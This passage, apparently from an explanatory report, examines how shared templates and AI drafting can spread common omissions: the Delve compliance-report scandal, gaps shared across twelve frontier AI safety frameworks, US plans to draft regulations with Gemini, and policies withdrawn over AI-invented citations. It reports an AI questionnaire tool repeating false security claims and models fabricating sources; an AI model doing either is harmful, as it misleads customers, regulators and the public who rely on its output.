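The reply is much weaker for the system descriptions and test results, as two exceptions show. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, replaced the standard description with its own detailed one, but its controls, tests and conclusions were the same as in the other reports. The auditor's section therefore had no tests for many of the measures Duos Edge had described. The coding startup Lovable used a different audit firm, Prescient Assurance, and the tests in its report were specific to Lovable, but the system description kept the template's text and grammatical errors. The standard was the same in both cases, and the text was distinctive only where someone other than Delve had written it. The sample is tiny and DeepDelver chose it, but it suggests that the similarity came more from the drafter than from the standard.

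Delve says that auditors supplied the templates. If so, the common source was an accounting firm instead of a software company, but the conclusions would still have been written before anyone saw the evidence. One leaked draft had one firm's cover and another firm's licence number, which would be odd if each firm had supplied its own text.

According to DeepDelver, Delve offered every client the same ten default risks for its risk assessment, one for each category of threat. This template attracted little attention, but it may be the most important of Delve's templates as a source of shared omissions. A company that handles medical records and one that sells a dictation app could both accept the same ten risks and miss any hazard outside the list. Nobody appears to have worked out which hazards the list leaves out, or how many clients added their own.

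A standard list of ten sensible risks may still be better than what a startup would write by itself, and it saves considerable time. DeepDelver's company spent about 4 hours on the process plus 2 for each employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do it properly. But the list protects a company only if somebody acts on it. The client was the first to review the template, and DeepDelver admits that its company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them.

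### Where the matter stands

Soon after the allegations, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to Delve's rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In early April 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed the decision, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026), which described the allegations as still contested. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) also referred to them only as allegations.

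The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises action against any members who broke professional standards and says it refers cases to state regulators, but it announces no finding. State boards have authority because state law allows only licensed accountants to carry out SOC 2 examinations, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains. Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January. New criteria alone would not stop one vendor from writing every company's answers to them.

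WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action that followed the scandal. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes a case filed in California on 1 April 2026, but that case is against another company, Mercor, over Mercor's own security. There seems to be no judgment against Delve as of early December 2026.

### Why rewording hides a common source

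Delve sold its product as AI. *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*, an announcement by its lead investor, Insight Partners, described AI agents that save companies hundreds of hours of manual work. DeepDelver describes the product as a set of pre-filled forms with gaps for names and dates, plus a chatbot that gave generic advice. Delve rejects this and says it has more than 120 automated integrations. If DeepDelver is right, the leaked reports are evidence about templates and have little bearing on what happens when a language model does the writing.

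AI had a larger role in answering the security questionnaires that large customers often send to suppliers. Delve had a tool that drafted answers from the supplier's own policies, and it answered about 70 percent of the questions for DeepDelver's company. Because the policies contained false statements, the answers included false claims that the company managed its laptops centrally and had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The tool had carried errors from the template into answers to questions that the template's writer had never seen.

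A template program copies a fixed text and fills in the gaps, so every copy keeps the same typing errors and a simple search will find the copies. A language model writes each text afresh and adjusts it to what the user has said about the company. For example, the template has a sentence, missing its verb, claiming that staff connect remotely through a bastion host (a guarded gateway server) with a virtual private network. A model would have supplied the verb, and it could write for one client that "employees reach our servers through an encrypted tunnel and a single hardened entry point", and for another that "nobody can log in from outside without first passing a secured gateway". Both sentences make the same claim, and both are false if no gateway exists, but a search for one would not find the other.

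An investigator could still compare the substance by listing each report's claims and omissions, setting aside whatever the standard requires. Several companies' reports might share an unusual claim or the same gap. A shared claim or gap is weaker evidence than a repeated typing error, since two careful writers can independently forget the same hazard.

Ordinary readers would lose more, because a model can make a generic report look tailored by mentioning the company's products and cloud provider in every paragraph. Journal of Accountancy advises companies to check whether a report seems tailored to the system it describes, and notes that a savvy business partner will spot a cookie-cutter one. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Oliver asks whether anyone monitors how many reports an audit firm signs and how uniform they are. Comparing the wording of reports would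 have caught the Delve drafts immediately, but would miss the same claims if a model had rewritten them.

Two kinds of check don't depend on wording. First, an auditor can ask whether the backup log exists, and a model with access to each client's cloud settings could check this for every client with little effort. Second, an auditor can examine a record of where each draft came from, such as the leaked spreadsheet, which had a row for each draft and the details that went into it. For a language model, the equivalent would be a log of the instructions and source documents behind each draft, which the supplier would have to keep and let a regulator see.

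## Safety frameworks of the companies that build advanced AI

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies called frontier safety frameworks. These cover catastrophic risks, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon, or a model escaping human control. In most of them, the company names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and lists the precautions it will take if a model has it. OpenAI, for example, has promised to halt development if its models speed up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

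Unlike the oil companies and Delve's clients, these companies did not all buy their policies from one supplier. Their frameworks therefore give some idea of how often institutions miss the same things without a shared drafter, which provides a baseline for judging how much AI drafting could add to the problem. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies could easily have used their own models to draft and edit, and the assessments discussed here graded the finished documents without examining how they were written. If the companies did use models, though, each presumably used its own.

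### Pressures towards a common form

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by the Washington research institute CSIS. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Nobody could force them to comply, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six signatories, including the French company Mistral, had not yet published a framework. Even so, the pledge put mild coercive pressure on AI companies, because they depend on governments for contracts and goodwill. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

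Later companies could imitate earlier frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Some of the wording suggests borrowing. OpenAI and Meta both limit their frameworks to risks that are, among other things, plausible, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". They are unlikely to have arrived at that last phrase independently, though they may have taken it from a common source. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, both promise to seek outside advice on their "capability and safeguards assessments".

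The test that OpenAI and Meta share matters more than shared wording normally would, because it determines which hazards their frameworks cover. A harm that builds up slowly and could in principle be reversed, such as a loss of trust in public information, would probably fail the test at both companies. So might an existing harm that AI makes only somewhat worse. A company needs some such test, since a framework that covered every risk would be unusable. But Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explained why the risks it had left out failed the test.

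The normative pressure comes from shared advisers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, publicly supported a California safety bill, SB 1047, and after the governor vetoed it, he led a working group on the EU's Code of Practice for AI companies. Rishi Bommasani, whose research on hiring systems gave rise to the component-sharing hypothesis, helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote California's report on AI policy. According to CSIS, many of the same campaign groups worked on both the Code and the state bills, and some had the same funders. Some advisers also help draft companies' frameworks. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, contributed to G42's.

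METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a guide to the features that recur across the frameworks, such as a timetable for testing and a procedure for updates. A company writing its first framework could use the guide as an outline. METR stresses that the policies still differ substantially, and that NVIDIA and Cohere, for example, give more space to risks in particular fields of use.

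Companies now face stronger legal pressure to adopt safety frameworks. They can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026 and found the same four requirements in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

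The numbers that companies use to define a catastrophe show some of this pressure. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. In August 2025, xAI used 100 deaths and $1 billion, the figures in several state bills before legislators lowered the number of deaths. OpenAI's threshold is much higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic also keeps its original policy for more extreme dangers, so a legal definition doesn't necessarily replace a company's own.

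Legislators also imitate one another. New York's bill originally required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and barred companies from releasing models that posed too high a risk. The final law dropped all three provisions and matched California's in scope. CSIS suggests that California's law, SB 53, had a "lock-in effect", meaning that once a version existed that the industry would tolerate, other states moved towards it. The bills that passed were also the ones closest to what companies already did. If the early frameworks omitted something, the law could therefore omit it too, and so could the framework of every company that writes only what the law requires.

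But differences between the laws can bring a dropped hazard back into companies' frameworks. None of the state laws that CSIS examined covers large-scale manipulation of the public, but the EU Code does. In 2025 Google DeepMind was the only one of 12 companies whose framework covered manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic's compliance framework now has two levels of manipulation risk, probably because of the Code. Illinois has likewise required outside evaluation after California and New York dropped it.

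### What twelve frameworks leave out together

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they took mostly from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgement, 25 percent for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100 percent. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores. The grades measure what a company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that its framework had led readers to expect.

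When the criteria were weighted by importance, Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. G42 came third with 24, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A composite of the best score that any company achieved on each criterion reached only 54 percent.

The composite score of 54 percent looks low for 12 documents combined, but it does not show that the frameworks have converged. If each framework covered 18 percent of the criteria, chosen independently, together they would cover 1 − 0.82¹², or about 91 percent. That figure can't be compared with the 54 percent, because the scores are grades and don't measure coverage. If all 12 companies discussed a criterion in entirely different ways and none scored above 50 percent on it, the composite would also score at most 50 percent on it.

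The full table of 780 scores allows a fairer test. Suppose that a score of 10 percent or less counts as an omission. On average, a company omits 62 percent of the criteria. If omissions were independent at that rate, all 12 companies would omit the same criterion with a probability of 0.62¹², or about 0.3 percent, so one would expect 0.2 shared omissions among the 65. There are nine:

| Missing or barely mentioned in all 12 frameworks | Criteria | Highest score |
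|---|---|---|
| A search for unknown kinds of risk before release, by staff or by outsiders | 2 | 10% |
| A way to use the results of simulated attacks to improve the company's picture of how harm could happen | 1 | 10% |
| A stated limit on acceptable risk that includes probabilities | 2 | 10% and 0% |
| Consultation about that limit, or reasons for departing from other industries' limits | 2 | 10% and 0% |
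| A number for how well safeguards against misuse must work | 1 | 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 1 | 0% |

Together, the frameworks address 56 of the 65 criteria, or 86 percent, at least in part. The composite falls short of a perfect score mostly because the frameworks cover some criteria only superficially, and to a lesser extent because none of them addresses the other nine. Those nine criteria represent fewer than nine separate gaps, since a company that gives no probabilities at all fails two criteria at once.

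Companies could share some of these gaps without copying each other, because some criteria are hard to meet. If each of the 12 companies independently has a 95 percent chance of omitting a criterion, there is a 54 percent chance that all of them omit it (0.95¹² = 0.54). Nobody has good data on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so it is unsurprising that nobody has published a limit on that probability.

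The other gaps are harder to excuse in this way. A promise not to interfere with evaluators takes one sentence, and a company can consult a regulator without any new science. These gaps probably exist because the companies share an interest in keeping their freedom of action. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for identifying unknown risks and acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. It dropped the workstream from the later version, which made that gap universal.

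These figures give a rough estimate of r, the correlation between institutions' misses in the earlier formula. With p = 0.62, n = 12 and nine joint omissions among 65 criteria, r is about 0.2. This estimate does not separate the effects of imitation, common interests and the difficulty of the criteria. The formula also fits badly at the other end, where it predicts about five criteria that every company addresses and there are none. Still, the estimate supports sceptics of the monoculture argument, because it is close to 0.25, the value of r at which the more accurate shared drafter in the earlier example added no joint risk. However, AI companies are a small and closely connected industry, and hospitals or ports may err more independently.

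### How far copying would help

A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues make this strong argument for copying. The typical framework contains so little that more content would help its readers far more than greater similarity to other frameworks would hurt them. Several good practices would also be easy to adopt, such as the regular safety drills in NVIDIA's framework.

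The composite scores 20 points higher than Anthropic's framework only because other companies' frameworks did better on some criteria. Cohere, last overall, had the clearest process for deciding which risks were most severe and probable. Naver, a South Korean company that scored 10 percent overall, earned 90 percent for stating how often it would test its models. Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. If all 12 companies had copied Anthropic's framework in 2025, the median would have nearly doubled to 34 percent, but the composite would have fallen to the same figure, and no company would have had a better example to learn from.

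Copying the composite would have a similar effect at a higher level. Every framework would improve but still have the nine gaps. These would be harder to notice because a reviewer comparing any two frameworks would find them in agreement. A model asked to draft a framework from the best published examples would probably produce something close to this composite. It would be unlikely to add anything missing from those examples unless its user also supplied a list of hazards from elsewhere.

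How much a loss of diversity matters depends on the subject. In risk governance, which covers boards, audits and lines of responsibility, the median is 20 percent and the composite is 75 percent. Banks and nuclear operators worked out good practice here long ago, so an AI company loses little by adopting it. In risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how to set limits and measure danger, the composite is only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. If so, it is more useful for companies to try different approaches than to settle on one. Companies already differ, and no one knows yet which approach works best. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score a risk, Meta traces the causal steps to each catastrophe, and xAI identifies five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where its models should withhold help.

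The list of criteria can itself become a template. SaferAI based its 65 criteria on its own earlier paper, and G42, which it advised, came third. SaferAI discloses the connection, and there is nothing improper in it. But a company that wrote its framework to score well would cover the 65 criteria and might neglect anything SaferAI had not thought of. The criteria mostly concern procedures, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that a framework listed every serious hazard.

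### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks also contain clauses that could make companies fail together even if each had drafted its text alone. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its framework, so on this point the frameworks became more alike in substance.

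The reasoning behind the clause is defensible for one company. If a rival already sells an unsafe model, a careful company that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But when several companies have the same clause, one company's lapse gives a second a reason to relax its standards, and a third can then point to both. According to Stelling and colleagues, this could lower standards collectively. The clause can therefore spread a failure from one company to the next, which a drafting error shared by five plans need not do.

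The two frameworks that changed during the assessment, xAI's and Google DeepMind's, also became vaguer. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might give outside testers some documents. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks could encourage more vagueness, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

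SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores above describe the frameworks as they were in 2025. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published grades from a panel of seven experts who considered the same four areas of risk management. The panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Some gaps had narrowed. For example, Meta's new framework covers loss of control and uses test scores to classify some cyber risks.

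The institute found that the newer frameworks were more complete but still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides, much the same weaknesses SaferAI had found. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it dropped its pledge in February 2026, so outsiders can at least judge whether the change was a correction or a retreat.

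### Comparing policies by machine

Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words explaining their scores. Nobody could do that by hand for the policies of every hospital or university. A language model could read and compare the documents, but the result depends on which model is used.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a study done at the Japan AI Safety Institute, compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents, mostly from governments and international bodies. ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities in each document and sorted them into 15 categories. Five other models then scored how similar each pair of documents was in each category, from 0 to 5. Their scores differed noticeably even though they had the same instructions, especially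 on how to label AI-generated content.

Three human experts scored two of the nine pairs. They mostly agreed, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average, a large error on a scale of 5. The true disagreement may be larger, because the experts worked from extracts and summaries that models had prepared. The extraction also never varied, so the experiment could not show what a different model would have missed at that stage. Stronger models with better instructions might come closer to the experts, since the prompts contained no worked examples or detailed scoring guide.

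The choice of scoring model limits what anyone can conclude from an automated study of convergence. If researchers scored policies from 2022 with one model and policies from 2026 with another, the change of model could look like a change in the policies. Using one model throughout would avoid that problem, but the scores would still reflect that model's biases. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models.

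Their scoring rule also makes shared omissions hard to study. If either document contains nothing in a category, the pair scores 0, the same score given to documents that are mostly different. Two policies that both ignore a hazard are therefore counted as dissimilar on that hazard. The single SBERT scores used to compare university AI policies have a related weakness, since they measure only the similarity of the text that is present. To find a shared omission, a researcher needs a list of what the policies should contain, drawn up independently of the policies.

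## Government rules and policies drafted with AI

Part of the oil companies' false confidence came from a formula in federal rules, and a flaw in a rule can affect every company that follows it. Some regulators now want to use language models to help write rules. In January 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The report was based on department records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

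### The Transportation Department's plan

To make a rule, a US agency generally publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and then issues a final version with a detailed justification. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important drafts. A complex rule can take years. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to notes of a January meeting, he said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

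More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. One recalled the presenter saying that it could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency describes a planned rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part companies must obey.

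That gap makes the 80 to 90 percent figure hard to interpret. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, and much of that is explanatory preamble, so a model could write most of the words without choosing any of the requirements. An agency uses the preamble to show which dangers and alternatives it considered, and a court can strike down a rule if the reasoning is poor. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the preamble as "word salad". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency probably can't meet its legal duties by proofreading a model's output, though he concedes that no court has tested the point.

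Supporters of the plan mainly cite speed, which matters for safety because a hazard stays unregulated while officials write the rule. Zerzan told colleagues that the department wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good. On a charitable reading, he meant that an adequate rule now may prevent more accidents than an excellent one in three years, which is also the argument for giving a small clinic a competent standard policy. But he also said, "We're flooding the zone," which suggests that he cared more about the number of rules than about any particular hazard.

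Several employees who saw the demonstration were alarmed. They said that writing rules takes expertise in the subject and in existing statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. Some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience, and one employee thought the presenter expected them to become proofreaders. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

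The department had also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. More than 100 of those who left were lawyers. The losses give the department more reason to use AI but leave fewer people who could notice what a draft omits.

The plan may have been less advanced than it sounded. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one told ProPublica it was "very much a marketing thing". A few months earlier, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) had acknowledged that the department lacked some of the technical capabilities needed to carry out its AI plans at scale. Gemini has presumably improved since the demonstration, so its poor draft is weak evidence of what the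 department could produce now.

### What has followed

By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee briefed on the matter, but had not published it. It is unclear whether that rule, or any other that Gemini drafted, has since taken effect.

Agencies have been more open about using AI on the comments they receive. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI to sort comments by topic and sentiment. Comments are one of the few ways outsiders can tell an agency about a hazard it has overlooked, and an agency that only counted supporters and opponents, without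 reading the comments for substance, would miss those warnings.

An associate of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, created a more ambitious tool, SweetREX. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that it could pick out regulations to repeal, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with as much or as little human oversight as the agency chose. Skerry works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the project. The tool's creator pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development and planned to offer it to other agencies, but it is unclear whether anyone has used it. If several agencies used it, a flaw in its criteria could lead them all to repeal protections they should have kept.

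Officials disagree about how closely people can supervise such tools. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said in October that his agency no longer had the staff to keep a person involved in every AI task. Rojas was talking about computer systems, and he wanted tight limits on what AI could do in them. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping people involved. Rule-writing offices that have lost staff face a similar choice about how to supervise AI.

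### One regulator compared with many companies

When many companies draft their policies with one model, their errors may become correlated. Government rules already create this correlation because they bind every company in an industry. If a rule on pipeline inspection omits a type of corrosion, every operator that does only what the rule requires will miss it too, whether a person or Gemini wrote the rule. For those operators, r in the earlier formula is already close to 1, so their joint risk depends mainly on p, the chance that the regulator misses the hazard. An AI model that lowered p would make the whole industry safer.

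The regulator's use of AI could still reduce two kinds of variety. The first is variety between agencies. For example, different officials write the rules for carrying lithium batteries by truck, train and aircraft and for storing them in warehouses. If one office thinks of a danger that the others missed, they can borrow its rule. An office is less likely to notice such a danger if every office starts from the same model's draft. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that more than 3.4 million people across the US government were using AI in May, partly because of government-wide deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. So agencies have at least three models to choose from, although those models may miss some of the same dangers. Agencies also borrowed from one another long before AI, and nobody appears to have measured how much their rules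 differed then.

The second kind of variety is among the agency's own engineers. Engineers who receive a finished draft are more likely to check whether its sentences are correct than to ask what could go wrong, as they would have to if they started from a blank page. Different engineers would also have started in different places, and their arguments might have revealed a hazard that none would have listed alone. An agency could keep much of this variety by having its specialists write down the hazards before anyone opens Gemini, then using the model to turn their list into a draft. That would take more than 20 minutes but could still save months. Academics interviewed by ProPublica likewise thought AI could be useful as a research assistant with plenty of supervision.

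### Policies with invented sources

The documented failures of AI-assisted drafting in government mostly involve citations of studies that don't exist. The best-documented case is South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the cabinet approved on 25 March 2026 and the communications department published for comment on 10 April. On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft, and the next day News24 reported that some of the draft's sources were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April in a statement quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). At least 6 of the 67 references were invented, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

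Malatsi first said the "most plausible" explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). In May the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. She traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, but she would not confirm that the false references had come from it. It is therefore established that AI was used in drafting, but only suspected that AI invented the sources. If they did come from the Chilean document, the error passed from one government's papers into another's, much as references to walruses may have passed from the regulator's studies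 into the oil companies' plans.

Nobody in the department had caught the problem. ITWeb reported that Malatsi told the committee his office had not checked each reference, and that the department had been "vulnerable" without disclosure or a system for verifying sources. The department now plans to publish a new draft in January 2027, after a panel of outside experts reviews its evidence and references. South Africa's Home Affairs department also suspended two senior officials over the use of AI in a white paper, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*.

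In the United States, the evidence that AI was involved is weaker. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two funding notices for its programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. They required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued over the policy, could not find five of the seven as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in journals other than the ones cited. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that one of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions.

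In a 19 August opinion for the U.S. District Court in Washington (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, so its role is only suspected. He based his decision on other grounds, concluding that the policy was probably unlawful because its terms were vague, it ran counter to the evidence, and HHS had not acknowledged that it was changing course. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling but did not restore the grants it had already cancelled.

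AI use was also suspected in an earlier case, the "MAHA Report", an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which the White House published in 2025. The Washington Post found that some of its references appeared to be AI-generated, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*.

These documents were identified because somebody checked their references, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. People also cited papers wrongly before AI, and a slightly wrong title listed under the wrong journal could be a human error. A person is much less likely to invent two whole articles by accident.

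### Why omissions are harder to find

Talmor could find the false citations without knowing anything about teenage pregnancy, because she only had to check whether each title appeared in the journal cited. Software can do the same check on every reference in a document within minutes, so this kind of error should become rarer as agencies learn to look for it.

The omissions in the same notices were much harder to establish. Cooper found that HHS had not addressed the poor evidence for teaching abstinence alone. It also seemed to have ignored evidence that frightening teenagers about the risks of contraception makes them less likely to use it. The notices did not discuss how letting parents withdraw their children from part of a course might weaken it. The court learned of these gaps from sworn statements by people who knew the field or ran such programmes, and who stood to lose their funding.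 HHS may have left the evidence out deliberately, and nothing suggests that AI was responsible. Still, recognising what was missing took specialist knowledge, whereas anyone with a library could have caught the bad citations.

An American court can set aside a rule if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". But judges depend on the parties to point out what is missing, and the parties can do so only if they know about it. A county that has taught teenagers for years can list what HHS ignored, but there may be nobody who can point out a new railway hazard until after an accident.

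Comparing drafts is also better at catching invented sources than omissions. Language models choose their words partly at random. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that the same request will not necessarily produce the same text twice. A model that invents a study to support a claim may therefore invent a different one next time, and an official who compares the two drafts will see that something is wrong. This check is not reliable, because people also copy false references from one document to another.

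Asking for several drafts can also reveal an accidental omission. If a model mentions a hazard in 30 percent of its drafts, an official who asks for ten separate drafts has a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97). But if the model never mentions the hazard, all ten drafts will omit it, and their agreement may reassure the official that nothing is missing. Fourie and colleagues note that what is absent from a model's training text is largely absent from its output. A hazard that nobody has written much about is therefore likely to be missing from every draft unless the official supplies it.

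Invented citations are accidentally useful to readers because, like the walruses, they show that nobody checked the document carefully and that the rest of it deserves suspicion. Once agencies use software that removes false citations, their drafts will be more accurate, but a careless draft will be harder to recognise.

### What agencies must keep

A log of instructions and drafts, like the spreadsheet leaked from Delve, would let an investigator trace how an agency wrote a rule. The Federal Records Act determines how much of such a log US agencies must keep. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued a memo on how the act applies to AI, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

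Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends on how the agency uses it. Relevant uses include relying on it to make a decision, sharing it with colleagues and saving it in an agency system for official business. Using an AI system does not in itself create a record. Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulates are generally not records, and officials may delete them.

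Suppose a rail official asks Gemini for a first draft, rewrites it alone and sends colleagues only the new version. Gemini's draft and the official's instructions may not count as records, although the agency could decide otherwise if they influenced the rule. If the official circulates Gemini's draft, it probably is a record, but the agency may be able to classify it as "intermediary" and destroy it as soon as the next version exists. Either way, the agency can end up with a finished rule and nothing to show which hazards came from the official, which came from Gemini, and which the official deleted.

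The guidance departs less from past practice than it seems to, because agencies have never had to keep every rough draft. Storing every question that millions of employees ask a chatbot would also produce an unusable archive. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, so it does not settle what an agency must keep or hand over in a lawsuit. Agencies may also choose to keep more than the memo requires. The National Archives gives the example of officials who search for documents in response to a public request. Their agency may require them to save the instructions they gave the AI, in case they later have to describe the search under oath. The Transportation Department could adopt the same practice for safety rules.

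The old approach to drafts works less well with AI, though. When a person wrote the first draft, an investigator could later ask them why it left out a hazard. If the investigator asked Gemini a year later, it would produce a plausible answer but not a record of what happened, and Google may have replaced the model by then. Without records, a researcher who finds the same gap in two agencies' rules also can't tell whether a shared model caused it. Ascher urges campaigners to press the Transportation Department, in court and in comments on its proposals, to disclose when it has used AI.

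### A proposed standard of conduct

The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa published in July 2026, offer policymakers a short code of conduct. The name stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency:

- **Control:** Policymakers decide what to use a model for, choose the model deliberately and stay able to do the work without it.
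- **Rigour:** They treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources and expert judgement.
- **Accountability:** A named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- **Fairness:** They look for people and ideas that the model has under-represented, and draw on sources from beyond the model to fill the gaps.
- **Transparency:** They state where and how they used the model, in more detail when it affected the substance than when it only improved the language.

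Rigour would have caught the false references in South Africa and at HHS. It would be less help in finding a missing hazard, because an official can check every statement in a draft without noticing what the draft leaves out. Fairness would help more with omissions. Fourie and colleagues are mainly concerned with communities and countries that appear too little in the training text, but a safety officer could apply the same practice to hazards by asking what the model is likely to have missed, then consulting accident reports or the people who do the work.

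The CRAFT principle of control applies directly to the Transportation Department, since an agency that replaces departing rule writers with Gemini may lose the ability to work without it. The transparency principle can be hard to apply to editing. The South African officials said they had used ChatGPT only for editing, which would call for a fairly brief disclosure under the CRAFT principles. Yet an edit can remove a warning or add a source, and the person who asked for it may not notice.

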